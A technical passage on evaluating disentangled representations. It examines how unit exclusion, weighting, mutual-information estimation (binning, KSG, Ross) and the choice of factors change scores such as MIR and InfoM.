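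The two scores agree when every active unit carries information about only one factor, since both are then 1, and when all factors have the same entropy. In Falcor3D, where every factor has five or six values, the scores should be nearly equal. They differ greatly only when units mix factors with different entropies, and an evaluator can check the information table to see which factors are involved.

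If only one score can be reported, InfoM is the better choice for discrete factors of unequal size, because it gives 0 to a unit that determines every factor. MIR is safer when the factors are continuous and the number of steps would be arbitrary. Reporting both takes little extra work. Hsu and colleagues' code repository, *latent quantization*, includes a standalone file that computes InfoM, and multiplying each column of the normalised table by its factor's entropy recovers the values in bits. Publishing the factor entropies with the table would let readers do this conversion.

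## Excluding inactive units and averaging over the rest

A unit with the same activity on every input carries no information. Its row of the information table contains only zeros, so its preferred-factor share is 0/0 and MIR has to exclude it. A unit that varies slightly is harder to deal with because its share is defined. U3, with entries of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 bits, has a share of 0.5. MIR weights all units equally, so when U3 is averaged with U1, U2 and U4, it gets a quarter of the weight despite supplying less than 1% of the information in the table. Including it lowers the mean share from 0.667 to 0.625, MIR from 0.5 to 0.44, and InfoM from 0.675 to 0.55.

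Some networks produce many inactive units. A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes each input as a mean plus random noise for every latent, and its training penalises codes that differ from pure standard noise. A β-VAE multiplies this penalty by a number β. If a latent doesn't improve the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty, its mean shrinks to almost zero for every input. Hsu and colleagues report that a β-VAE on Falcor3D had an InfoM of 0.71 without its inactive latents and 0.47 with them. Their models for this dataset had 14 latents. If inactive latents score 0.27 on average, like random splits among seven factors, then seven or eight of them would explain the difference.

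MIR is the average of the units' rescaled shares, so including inactive units pulls it towards the score that noise gets. This raises the MIR of a network whose active units score lower than noise on average.

### Rules based on range

Whittington and colleagues exclude inactive neurons from both the sum of the shares and the number they divide it by. Their definition of MIR does not include a threshold for counting a neuron as inactive.

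Hsu and colleagues give an explicit rule for excluding inactive latents from InfoM, based on each latent's range (its highest value minus its lowest) over an evaluation sample of 10,000 images. They drop a discrete latent if its range is zero. They consider zero too strict for continuous latents, so they divide every range by the largest one and drop a latent if the result is below 1/20, a threshold they call a heuristic. *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology* (Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams, 2026) adopted the same rule.

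To justify dropping inactive latents, Hsu and colleagues changed one latent at a time and looked at the images the network generated. Changing an inactive latent had no visible effect, even for two latents on MPI3D that had substantial estimated information about background colour and camera height.

Mutual information does not depend on scale, so it can be high for a latent that the network ignores. For example, a latent's mean could follow the camera height in movements far smaller than the noise that the VAE adds during training. The decoder, the part of the network that generates the image, could not use these movements, but an evaluator who measures the mean without the noise would still find the information. A range rule does depend on scale, so it excludes such a latent. This is reasonable in a VAE, where the noise sets a natural scale.

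In other networks, activity may have no natural scale. Dividing a neuron's activity by 30 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 30 leaves the network's output and the neuron's mutual information unchanged, but it can move the neuron below the threshold.

Range also depends only on the two most extreme values. A discrete latent that has the same value on 9,999 images and a different value on one has a nonzero range, so it stays in the average. In the invented dataset, its estimated entries would be about 0.0003 bits for colour, 0.0002 for shape and 0.0001 for size, because a single picture has one colour, one shape and one size. Its rescaled share would be 0.25 under MIR and 0 under InfoM. An outlier can also exclude active units. If one continuous latent reaches 25 on a single image and all the others range from 0 to 1, the others have only 1/25 of the largest range and are excluded.

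### Other thresholds

An evaluator could instead exclude units whose variance or firing frequency falls below a threshold, or whose mutual information with every factor is no larger than chance would produce. The next table applies one version of each rule to four invented units, scored on 10,000 images. The largest range and variance come from a comparison unit whose activity is 1 on half the images and 0 on the rest.

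| Unit | Range at least 1/20 of largest | Variance at least 1/20 of largest | Fires on at least 1% of images | Information above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent except for one stray value of 1 | Kept | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| U1 with its activity divided by 30 | Dropped | Dropped | Kept | Kept |
| On for one image in 1,000, always a red object | Kept | Dropped | Dropped | Kept |
| Random noise between 0 and 1 | Kept | Kept | Kept | Dropped |

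Variance is less sensitive than range to a single outlier, but it has the same problem with scale and penalises units that fire rarely. The red detector's variance is 250 times smaller than the comparison unit's, even though both reach the same height. Firing frequency does not depend on scale, but it makes sense only for units with a resting value of zero. A latent that hovers around 5 fires on every image whether or not it carries information. The right cut-off also depends on the factors, since a detector for a rare value should fire rarely. (Dead features in sparse autoencoders, which never fire, are the easy case.)

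Filtering units by range keeps the red detector only if the sample includes an image on which it fires. A random sample of 1,000 images has a 37% chance of including none.

Testing for information above chance gives the right answer for all four units. An evaluator can shuffle the factor labels many times and check whether the real entry exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones. This test is better than a fixed minimum number of bits. The red detector carries only about 0.003 bits about colour, so a minimum of 0.01 bits would remove it and keep U3, which is much less selective.

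However, the result of a significance test depends on sample size. U3's entries are small but real, so U3 would pass with enough images. The test can also favour units that look selective by chance. At the usual 5% level, more than 200 of 1,000 pure-noise units would pass for at least one of five independent factors. They would pass because one entry happened to be large, which also raises their share. A stricter level reduces this problem, as does choosing the units on one half of the data and scoring them on the other. Rules based on activity don't use the labels, so they can't favour selective units in this way.

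The test also removes active units that follow something nobody labelled. Such a unit is not dead, so it needs a separate count.

A unit's effect on the output is another possible measure of its activity. Allen (2026), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, used it for VAEs trained on photographs of faces, moving each latent's value across a range and measuring the distance between the images generated at the two ends. In VAEs with independent noise for each latent, the usual design, these distances dropped sharply after the first group of latents. In VAEs that allowed the noise to be correlated across latents, they declined smoothly. A threshold placed at a sharp drop is fairly safe, because moving it a little reclassifies few latents. With a smooth decline, the number of active latents depends mostly on the threshold, so it is worth plotting the sorted activities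 before choosing a threshold.

### What the remaining units can hide

After exclusion, the score describes only the units that remain, so a network with one colour unit and 99 dead ones has a MIR of 1. The number of units excluded and the exclusion rule should be reported with the score, particularly in comparisons between models. Allen found that more latents became active as β decreased, so scores at two values of β may be averages over quite different numbers of units.

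Gupta and colleagues found an extreme case in a β-VAE with ten latents, which they trained on dSprites images that varied in all five factors (shape, scale, orientation and two position coordinates). InfoM was 0.82 when they divided each latent's values into 10 bins. They then scored the same network on subsets in which only two factors varied. On the 240 images that varied in scale and orientation, only one latent was active. It encoded scale, and no latent varied with orientation. InfoM was still 0.84, slightly higher than on the full dataset.

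InfoC, the measure of compactness that Hsu and colleagues defined alongside InfoM, was undefined. It divides the largest normalised entry in each factor's column by the column's sum and averages over the factors. It then corrects for the number of active units n in the same way that InfoM corrects for the number of factors:

InfoC = (mean column share − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

With one active unit, every column share is 1 and 1/n is also 1, so InfoC is 0/0. Gupta and colleagues conclude that these scores become trivial and uninformative when only one latent is active. The undefined InfoC at least alerts the reader, whereas an InfoM of 0.84 looks like a normal result. (It fell to 0.50 with 50 bins, which is a problem of estimation.)

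Keeping every latent with a high information estimate would not have solved the problem. Latents that were inactive on the full data had normalised entries for scale of up to 0.96 in the small subsets, but at most 0.20 on the full data. Gupta and colleagues attribute the higher values to upward bias from having so few images.

They recommend also reporting the largest normalised entry in each factor's column. This shows how much of the factor the best single unit captures, which InfoM does not measure. Given enough images for a reliable estimate, a low value for orientation would show that no single latent encodes it.

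### Information collapse

Information can also disappear from all the units at once. Vu and colleagues proved this for a simplified β-VAE with linear relationships and Gaussian variables. When β is above 1, repeatedly applying the conditions for an optimum shrinks the encoder's response to its input by a factor of β at each step, up to a bounded constant. The response and the mutual information between latents and factors both tend to zero, leaving only noise in the latents.

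MIG goes to zero with it, as does SAP, a similar score that uses squared correlations in place of mutual information. Vu and colleagues call the metrics degenerate in this state because they can no longer distinguish a well-separated code from an uninformative one. In simulations with 10 latents and 5 factors, SAP collapsed once β exceeded 1. In convolutional networks trained on dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D, MIG and SAP deteriorated more gradually, peaking at intermediate values of β and declining at large ones. Adding a second penalty on reconstruction error prevented the collapse in the linear model and made the scores more stable in the image models.

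Vu and colleagues did not test MIR or InfoM, but their formulas show how a share would change in the linear model. The mutual information between a latent and a factor with squared correlation S is −½ log₂(1 − S) bits. As the encoder's response shrinks, a latent's squared correlations all fall in the same proportion. Suppose a latent has squared correlations of 0.76 and 0.19 with two factors, and both fall to a hundredth of those values.

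| | First factor | Second factor | Gap | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.03 bits | 0.15 bits | 0.88 bits | 0.87 |
| After | 0.0055 bits | 0.0014 bits | 0.0041 bits | 0.80 |

After the latent has lost more than 99% of its information, the gap is nearly zero but the share has barely changed. MIR could therefore stay high until the collapse was complete if the mutual information were known exactly. If it were estimated, sampling error would dominate the score much earlier.

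The activity rule can miss this if its threshold is relative to the largest range. Such a threshold always keeps at least one unit, and it keeps all of them if all the latents shrink together. An absolute threshold avoids this problem but needs a meaningful scale, such as the noise level in a VAE.

The sweeps over β by Gupta and colleagues show that InfoM can rise or fall as β increases. On images of an object that varied only in hue and size, it fell from 0.98 at β = 15 to 0.29 at β = 20. On dSprites, it rose slightly from 0.82 at β = 10 to 0.85 at β = 20, while InfoC fell from 0.88 to 0.80. The sudden drop on the first dataset would be expected if the latents had collapsed together and all passed the relative threshold, although the scores alone don't prove it.

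### Weighting the units

Any threshold forces a yes-or-no decision about units like U3. The alternative is to keep every unit and give the less informative ones less weight. A natural weight is the sum of a unit's row. Multiplying each share by its row sum cancels the share's denominator, so the weighted average has a simple form:

weighted mean share = sum of the largest entries in all rows / sum of the whole table

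For U1, U2 and U4, this ratio is (2.0 + 0.9 + 0.6) / 5.0 = 0.70, which rescales to 0.55. Adding U3 changes it to 3.52 / 5.04 = 0.698, which still rescales to 0.55. A constant unit adds zero to both sums, so it no longer causes a division by zero unless every unit is constant.

Allen uses the same ratio in the *axis alignment score*, which averages it with its counterpart for columns:

axis alignment score = ½ × (sum of row maxima + sum of column maxima) / sum of the whole table

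The column half measures compactness, so copies lower the score. For the modular code A1 to A4, the row half is 6/6, but the column half is 5/6 because two units share the information about shape. The score is therefore 0.92, although MIR is 1. The score also has no correction for table size. If all the entries are equal, it is 0.29 for four units and three factors but 0.15 for ten units and five factors. An evaluator who wants only modularity can use the row half and rescale it as in MIR.

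DCI weights each unit by its share of the total importance, and MED does the same with mutual information. *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* computes these weights from column shares rather than bits, so every factor contributes equally to them. A unit's weight is the sum of the shares in its row divided by the sum of the whole table. In the example with all four units, U1 has 40% of the bits but a weight of 19%, because it shares colour with U2 and U4. U2's weight is 41% and U3's is 1%.

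| Score | Without U3 | With U3 |
|---|---|---|
| MIR, equal weights | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| MIR, weighted by bits | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| InfoM, equal weights | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| InfoM, weighted by normalised information | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Axis alignment score | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| MED | 0.66 | 0.65 |

U3 barely affects any of the weighted scores. However, weighting by information measures how specialised the unit carrying a typical bit is, whereas equal weighting measures how specialised a typical unit is, which matters to someone who plans to inspect and label units one at a time. Suppose a network has one unit with 3 bits about colour and 100 units that each have 0.01 bits about colour and 0.01 bits about shape. MIR is 0.26 with equal weights, because most of the units are mixed, and 0.70 with information weights, because the one clean unit has most of the information in the table.

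The weights also count shared information more than once. The colour column of the example table adds up to 3.52 bits, but colour has only 3 bits of entropy, so some units must carry the same information. A hundred copies of a clean unit would together get a hundred times its weight, and a mixed unit that is the only source of another factor could then have little effect on the average.

Weighting matters most in codes with many dimensions. The MED paper included codes from BYOL, which trains a network to predict its own code for one altered version of an image from another version. Some dimensions carried information about one factor, some about several, and some about none. An unweighted average would depend heavily on the uninformative dimensions.

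The same paper also proposes *top-k MED*, which assigns each dimension to the factor with its largest entry, keeps the k most specialised dimensions for each factor, and computes MED on those alone. The score can show that a code contains a well-separated subset, but it gives little information about the rest of the code. Selecting from a thousand dimensions also makes high scores easier to get by chance. Applying the same selection to a randomly rotated copy of the code would give a fair baseline.

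## Estimating mutual information from samples

Errors in estimating a real network's information table carry over into MIR and InfoM. An evaluator can estimate the table by counting if a unit has only a few levels, like the quantised latents of Hsu and colleagues. A continuous unit almost never takes the same value twice, so the evaluator has to group its values into bins or use the distances between them.

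### Counting in bins

The histogram estimator divides the unit's activity into bins and counts how many images fall into each combination of bin and factor value. Dividing the counts by the number of images N gives a proportion p(i, j) for bin i and value j, as well as the totals p(i) for the bin and p(j) for the value. The estimate is

I = Σ p(i, j) log₂ [p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))]

Suppose 1,000 images give these counts for a unit with two bins:

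| | Small object | Large object |
|---|---|---|
| Low activity | 400 | 100 |
| High activity | 100 | 400 |

If unit and size were independent, each cell would have a proportion of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The actual proportions are 0.4 and 0.1, so the estimate is 2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25), or 0.28 bits.

Carbonneau and colleagues give the same formula for *disentanglement_lib*, a widely used code library. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) computed MIG in this way from 10,000 images, with 20 bins per latent. It used the mean of each VAE latent, whereas the original MIG used sampled values, which carry less information because they include the VAE's noise.

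The placement of the bins matters as well as their number. Suppose a unit's activity is 1 for the first of the eight colours, 10 for the second, 100 for the third and so on up to 10 million. Twenty bins of equal width put the first six colours into the same bin, and the estimate drops from 3 bits to 1.06. Eight bins with equal numbers of images recover all 3 bits. Equal-count bins depend only on the order of the values, so stretching the activity scale doesn't affect them. They work badly for a neuron that is silent on most images, because thousands of identical zeros must go in the same bin.

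### Continuous factors and infinite information

If the factor is also continuous, the true mutual information may be infinite. When a unit reproduces an object's position exactly, each additional decimal place of its activity gives another decimal place of the position. *Estimating Mutual Information* gives the formula for two Gaussian variables with correlation r as −½ log₂(1 − r²) bits. This is 1.2 bits for a correlation of 0.9, 2.8 for 0.99 and 4.5 for 0.999, and it grows without limit as r approaches 1.

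A histogram estimate is always finite, but in the noiseless case the bins determine its value. With b equally filled bins for each variable, the estimate is log₂ b, or 3.3 bits for 10 bins and 5.6 for 50. If the unit is noisy, the true mutual information is finite and depends on the noise. When the noise is small compared with the range of positions, halving it adds about one bit.

The number of bins used for a continuous factor can distort the preferred-factor share. Suppose a unit's activity is the colour's number plus a position between 0 and 1. The activity determines both factors, so the unit is thoroughly mixed, but it carries infinite information about position and only 3 bits about colour. Dividing position into 20 bins gives a share of 4.3/7.3 = 0.59, provided the unit's activity is binned finely enough. With 1,000 bins the share is 0.77, and it approaches 1 as the bins shrink.

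*On the Theory and Algorithm for rigorous discretization* (2014) notes more generally that when continuous variables are binned, a single bin always gives an estimate of zero, and bins narrow enough to separate all N observations give log N, whatever the true mutual information. A larger sample raises this upper limit, so it doesn't settle which bin width to use. Carbonneau and colleagues describe the opposite pattern, in which information is highest with one bin and low with many, but this does not follow from their formula.

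Most benchmarks for InfoM avoid the infinite case because their factors are discrete, which limits every entry to the factor's entropy.

### Nearest neighbours

*Estimating Mutual Information* introduced an alternative without bins, usually called KSG after its authors Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger. It plots each image as a point, with the unit's activity x on one axis and the factor's value y on the other. For every point, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two points is the larger of their differences in x and y. It then counts how many points lie closer than this in x alone (nₓ) and in y alone (n_y). The estimate is

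I = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(nₓ + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)]

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. The result is in nats, and dividing by ln 2 ≈ 0.693 converts it to bits.

The formula compares the number of neighbours found with the number expected by chance. Suppose that, out of 10,000 images, 100 are close to a given image in x and 100 are close to it in y. If the variables were independent, about one image would be close in both. Finding three such images is evidence of a relationship, and the given image contributes a value of about 1.3 bits to the average.

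KSG estimates the entropies of x, y and the pair using the same distance for each sample, the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the (x, y) plane. Estimating each entropy from its own k-th neighbours would leave errors that do not cancel when the entropies are combined, because k-th neighbours are farther apart in the plane than along either axis.

KSG requires both variables to be continuous. Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, adapted it to a discrete factor and a continuous unit, the usual combination in this field. For a red image, the method finds the k-th closest activity among the other red images, then counts the images of any colour within that distance (m). The contribution of this image, again in nats, is

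ψ(N) − ψ(number of red images) + ψ(k) − ψ(m)

With 10,000 images, 1,250 of them red, and k = 3, the contribution is 1.87 bits if the third-closest red image is the sixth-closest image overall (m = 6). If the three closest images are all red, m is 3 and the contribution is the full 3 bits. If the unit is unrelated to colour, m is about 24 on average and the average contribution is roughly zero. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) applies the formula to right-or-wrong scores on single benchmark questions and a model's overall score.

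Nearest-neighbour methods assume that the density is constant within each neighbourhood, which fails where the density changes abruptly. They are also sensitive to repeated values, such as the thousands of zeros from a silent neuron. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024) warns that duplicates reduce the neighbour distance to zero and can seriously bias the result unless the analyst adds a little noise or transforms the variable.

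KSG also gives a finite estimate when the true mutual information is infinite. If x and y are identical, the formula reduces to ψ(N) − ψ(k). For k = 3, this is 12.0 bits with 10,000 images and 15.3 bits with 100,000, so the estimate depends on the sample size instead of a bin width.

### The upward bias of counting

Because of chance fluctuations, the histogram estimate of mutual information is positive even for a unit that carries no information. *Temporal coding of echo spectral shape in the bat auditory cortex* points out that a neuron that fires at random can look selective when the number of trials is limited.

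The size of the bias follows from the shape of the entropy formula. A cell with true probability p has an observed proportion that fluctuates around p with variance p(1 − p)/N. The function −p ln p curves downwards, so fluctuations lower its average. The reduction is approximately half the curvature, 1/p, times the variance:

½ × (1/p) × p(1 − p)/N = (1 − p)/(2N)

The probabilities sum to 1, so adding this up over K cells gives a total of (K − 1)/(2N), and the estimated entropy is too low by about that many nats.

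Mutual information equals the entropy of the unit plus the entropy of the factor minus their joint entropy. With B bins and V factor values, the joint distribution has BV cells. Its entropy has the largest error, and the minus sign turns this error into an overestimate:

bias = [(BV − 1) − (B − 1) − (V − 1)] / (2N) = (B − 1)(V − 1) / (2N) nats

The correction in bits is (B − 1)(V − 1) / (2N ln 2), where B is the number of bins, V the number of factor values and N the number of images. For 10,000 images, 20 bins and 10 factor values, this is 171/13,863, or about 0.012 bits. *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) states the same correction in nats, without the ln 2.

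The formula assumes that every bin can occur with every factor value, as it can for a noise unit. *Noise-invariant representations of sound emerge along the canonical cortical hierarchy* used a more general version, which counts the bins that occur with each stimulus, for single neurons in the auditory cortex. For U1, the four-level unit in which each colour produces only one level, this version gives a small negative bias of −3/(2N ln 2) bits for the colour entry.

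The approximation also fails when there are too few images to fill the cells. With 200 images, 50 bins and a factor with 40 values, the formula gives a bias of 6.9 bits, which is more than the factor's entropy of 5.3 bits. According to *Efficient population coding of naturalistic whisker motion in the ventro-posterior medial thalamus*, the effectiveness of bias correction depends mainly on the ratio of trials per stimulus to possible responses. In the invented dataset, 10,000 images provide 1,250 per colour, or about 62 for each of 20 bins. A factor with 40 values would have only 12 or 13 images per bin for each value.

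### What the bias does to a noise unit

A bias of a hundredth of a bit hardly affects U1, which carries 2 bits about colour. But a pure-noise unit has no real information, so its whole row comes from the bias. Colour has 8 values, shape 4 and size 2, so the expected entries are in the ratio 7:3:1. With 10,000 images and 20 bins, they are about 0.0096, 0.0041 and 0.0014 bits.

The share computed from these expected entries is 7/11 = 0.64, which rescales to a score of 0.45. InfoM divides the entries by entropies of 3, 2 and 1 bits, which changes their ratio to 2.33 : 1.5 : 1 and the score to 0.22. Neither score depends on the number of images or bins, because both numbers cancel in the ratio. With ten times as many images, every entry would be a tenth as large, but the scores would not change.

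With 20 bins, the average score of real noise units would be close to these values, because the colour entry would almost always be the largest. With only two bins, another factor's entry would often be the largest by chance, and the average would be higher.

In the standard datasets, the bias also favours factors with many values. In MPI3D, the two coordinates of the robot arm have 40 values each, and the other factors have between two and four. The same calculation gives a noise unit a score of about 0.35 under MIR and 0.24 under InfoM, and its preferred factor is one of the coordinates. In Shapes3D, where the factors have between 4 and 15 values, the scores are 0.13 and 0.08.

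This limits what tests of sample size can show. Carbonneau and colleagues scored random linear mixtures of factors and found that most metrics needed only 1,000 samples for a fair estimate. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (Julka, Wang and Granitzer, 2024) found that most settled at around 10,000. A noise unit's score is also stable at those sizes, but its value is unrelated to the unit.

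*Estimating Mutual Information* found no systematic error in nearest-neighbour estimates for independent variables in any of its simulations, and conjectured without proof that there is none. If so, the entries of a noise unit scatter around zero, and some are negative. A noise unit can then get a perfect score if the evaluator replaces negative entries with zero. For example, if each of three entries were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, three noise units in eight would have exactly one positive entry and therefore a share of 1. The evaluator therefore still needs to exclude inactive units when the estimates are unbiased.

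### How much the estimator changes the score

Ross compared binning with the nearest-neighbour method on data whose mutual information was known. The discrete variable had three values, and the continuous one followed either square-wave or Gaussian distributions. Binning overestimated the mutual information when bins held few points and underestimated it when they held many. With 10,000 points, the best size was about 100 points per bin for the square waves and about 600 for the Gaussians, a difference that could not be predicted from the sample size or the frequencies of the three values. No single bin size beat the nearest-neighbour method on both distributions. The nearest-neighbour method gave good results for any small k, and Ross recommends k = 3.

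Hsu and colleagues compared the estimators on InfoM, using three models with continuous latents. They report that changing the bins had a "drastic effect" on InfoM and InfoC, with no clear way to choose between the results, whereas changing k made very little difference. They therefore used Ross's method with k = 3 for continuous latents. Together with Ross's tests, the stability across values of k is a good reason to prefer this method, but it does not prove that the estimates are accurate, since the true values for trained networks are unknown.

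Gupta and colleagues estimated mutual information using bins and published InfoM for several choices of bins. The table shows their results for a β-VAE with β = 10 on dSprites and FactoShapes. FactoShapes is their own set of rendered objects, which here varied only in hue and size.

| Dataset | 10 bins | 20 bins | 50 bins | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.823 | 0.784 | 0.709 | 0.709 |
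| FactoShapes | 0.981 | 0.965 | 0.933 | 0.954 |

Bias probably explains part of the decline. Adding bins raises the entries for factors that a unit doesn't encode, which lowers the unit's share. The effect is stronger in FactoShapes than you would expect from the number of latent bins, because the factors are continuous and need bins too. With 10,000 images, going from 10 to 50 bins for both variables would increase the bias from 0.006 to 0.17 bits. Finer bins can also reveal weak relationships that coarse ones hide, so the higher score is not necessarily wrong.

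On dSprites, the number of bins affected InfoM more than the choice among the larger values of β. With 10 bins, InfoM differed by at most 0.027 between β = 3 and β = 20, but at β = 10 it fell by 0.114 when the number of bins increased from 10 to 50. Of the seven β values tested, β = 20 scored highest with 10 or 50 bins and β = 10 scored highest with 20 bins, by small margins. β = 1 scored lowest with every number of bins.

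*Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* (2019) concludes from similar experiments that its scores can rank models once the number of bins is fixed. Its version of MIG was low with few bins, the reverse of the trend in InfoM. The results of Gupta and colleagues support ranking models with a fixed number of bins only when the differences between models are large. In *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024), using more bins made two newer metrics less sensitive to correlations between factors, but one of them more sensitive to irrelevant variation in the code.

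Julka and colleagues tested how a binned MIG and a KSG version handle nonlinear codes. They generated six factors and six units, with each unit an increasing function of one factor, so the correct score was always perfect. A parameter α made the function steeper at both ends, which crowded most of the activity into the middle bins. They used 20,000 points and repeated the test with 50 random seeds. The KSG version was more stable up to α = 0.6 and then gradually declined.

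Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score remained stable in the same test, even though it uses binned mutual information, probably because it divides by the largest entry, so a loss of information about the preferred factor mostly cancels. MIR and InfoM should benefit in the same way until the preferred entry is so small that bias in the other entries becomes noticeable.

### Corrections and their costs

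The fastest remedy, which takes almost no computation, is to subtract the bias given by the formula from each entry. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) recommends this when testing for independence, particularly with samples of up to 200. The correction is least reliable when the cells are sparse and the bias is greatest. It also requires deciding which bins to count. *Describing complex cells in primary visual cortex* avoided this by measuring the bias on features known to carry no information, at several bin widths, and looking up the value for the number of bins that each real feature occupied.

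Another approach extrapolates the estimate to an infinite sample. *Rate, not selectivity, determines neuronal population coding accuracy in auditory cortex* models the bias of an entropy estimate from M observations as c₁/M + c₂/M² and fits the constants. If the second term is negligible, halving the sample doubles the bias, so subtracting the half-sample estimate from twice the full-sample estimate cancels the bias but gives a noisier result.

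The shuffled-label baseline makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The evaluator corrects a single entry by subtracting the baseline's average over many shuffles. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination* used 100 shuffles for brain recordings. It reports that the correction matters most when the true information is low, and that the corrected scores slightly underestimate high values.

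The underestimate arises because shuffling lets every bin occur with every factor value, which does not happen with an informative unit. For example, a unit that fully determines size has almost no bias to remove, but with 20 bins and 200 images, shuffling would still subtract about 0.07 bits, leaving 0.93 of the 1 bit. With 10,000 images, the loss is 0.001 bits.

The subtraction has to come before the division that gives the share. Suppose the histogram estimates for U3 are 0.030, 0.014 and 0.011 bits, which are its true entries plus the expected bias for 20 bins. Subtracting the shuffled averages recovers the true entries of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 bits, which give a share of 0.5 instead of 0.54. The shuffled values can also provide the significance test for excluding inactive units. The main drawback is computation time. Running 100 shuffles for 1,000 units and 10 factors requires a million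 additional estimates, which is manageable for histograms but slow for nearest neighbours.

Held-out samples can remove a different error, which comes from selecting the largest entry. The largest of several noisy entries tends to be an overestimate, so the share is too high even if each entry is unbiased. An evaluator can choose the preferred factor on one half of the images and calculate the share on the other half. The entries still need correcting, because each half has twice the histogram bias of the full sample.

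Held-out images can provide a conservative estimate of mutual information. The evaluator uses half of the images to estimate the probability of each factor value given the unit's bin, then measures the average surprise, −log₂ of the probability assigned to the correct value, on the other half. Subtracting this average from the factor's entropy gives an estimate that is too low on average, because imperfect probabilities can only increase the expected surprise. The ordinary histogram estimate is usually too high, so the two together give a rough range. The probabilities need some smoothing, because a combination of bin and factor value missing from the first half would otherwise have probability zero and produce infinite surprise if it appeared in the second.

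Intervals show how much an estimate varies from sample to sample. *A robust estimator of mutual information for deep learning interpretability* (2022) fits a mixture of Gaussians to the data and reports an uncertainty for each estimate. In one example, the estimate was 0.026 ± 0.003 nats with seven Gaussians and 0.025 ± 0.003 nats with four, so the number of Gaussians made little difference.

An evaluator can estimate the sampling error of MIR or InfoM by recomputing the whole score on many resamples. The usual bootstrap draws images with replacement, which creates duplicates that disrupt nearest-neighbour methods. Smaller samples drawn without replacement avoid this, but the spread of their scores has to be scaled to the full sample size. If a program renders the images, drawing fresh samples is simpler. The intervals Hsu and colleagues report, such as 0.41 ± 0.03 for the ordinary autoencoder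 on Shapes3D, measure variation between training runs rather than sampling error.

A confidence interval does not reveal bias. With 20 bins, the scores of individual noise units would have a mean of about 0.45 and a standard deviation of about 0.07. The average over 100 such units would therefore have a standard error of only 0.007, even though that average depends entirely on how many values each factor has.

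## How the choice of factors changes the score

An information table has columns only for the factors the evaluator chose to list, so even a perfectly estimated MIR depends on that list as well as on the units. The following table shows scores for the same three units, U1, U2 and U4, against six lists of factors, using their true mutual information.

| List | MIR | InfoM |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, shape, size | 0.50 | 0.68 |
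| Colour, shape | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Colour, size | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Shape, size | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Colour, shape and size merged | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Colour twice, shape, size | 0.19 | 0.35 |

MIR ranges from 0.19 to 1 although neither the network nor the pictures have changed. (The row with the merged factor assumes that the units carry no extra information about combinations of shape and size.)

### Leaving a factor out

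Deleting size from the factors leaves U4 with one non-zero entry, 0.6 bits about colour. Its share rises from 0.5 to 1, and MIR rises from 0.5 to 0.67. U4 still responds to size, but that response now counts as noise. Chen and colleagues similarly omitted shape as a factor in dSprites and treated it as noise.

Deleting colour instead leaves U2 and U4 with one entry each, so both score 1. U1 carries no information about either remaining factor, so its share is 0/0 and the table omits it. A rule based on activity would keep U1, because its activity varies as much as before, but its estimated share would then be entirely due to sampling error.

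Omitting a factor can also lower the score if that factor is correlated with the listed ones. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* demonstrates this with a recurrent network that learned to report its displacement from three objects. The objects stood at random positions in half of the rooms and clustered along a line in the other half, so their positions were correlated. Each unit encoded only one object, but the units for the third object would look mixed to an experimenter who knew about only the other two. The paper suggests that some of the mixed neurons in brain recordings may have the same explanation. In the simplest case, a unit copies an unlisted factor that is equally correlated with the only two listed ones, so its two entries are equal and it scores 0.

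*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* proposes a score that takes unlisted variables into account. *Minimality* divides a unit's largest entry by all the information that the unit carries about the input, instead of by the sum of its row. If the input fixes the unit's activity, this total is the entropy of the activity after binning:

minimality = max I(factor; unit) / H(unit)

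U4 carries 0.6 bits about each of two independent factors, so its entropy is at least 1.2 bits and its minimality is at most 0.5, whether or not the list of factors includes size. In one of the paper's tests, each unit followed one factor plus some irrelevant variation. Minimality was the only metric that fell as the irrelevant variation increased.

The drawback is that the unit's entropy depends on the bins. Suppose a unit follows size perfectly but varies a little among objects of the same size. With two bins its minimality is 1, but with twenty equally filled bins its entropy is 4.3 bits and its minimality is 0.23.

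### Splitting and merging

An evaluator can list an object's position as one factor or as two coordinates. Suppose a unit is on only when the object is in the top left quarter of the picture. The unit carries 0.31 bits about whether the object is in the left or right half, and the same amount about whether it is in the top or bottom half. If these are the only two factors, the unit scores 0. But it carries 0.81 bits about which quarter the object is in, so it scores 1 if position is listed as one factor among several.

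Grid cells in the rodent brain fire at a regular lattice of locations, so they are selective for location but not for either coordinate. Whittington and colleagues had such cells in mind, and they model a rodent task with two spatial factors, the animal's location in the room and its location relative to an object. Listing each location as a single factor suits the study of these cells, but an engineer who wants a separate control for each coordinate would list the coordinates separately.

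Merging factors can also hide the fact that a unit mixes them. Unit B2 from the compact code, which mixes shape and size, has a share of 2/3. Merging shape and size into a single factor, "kind of object", raises its share to 1. If all factors were merged into one, every informative unit would have a share of 1, and MIR would be 0/0 because 1 − 1/F is zero. In the table above, however, merging shape and size lowered the score, because U2 and U4 still divide their information evenly between two factors, and an even split scores 0 when there are only two factors.

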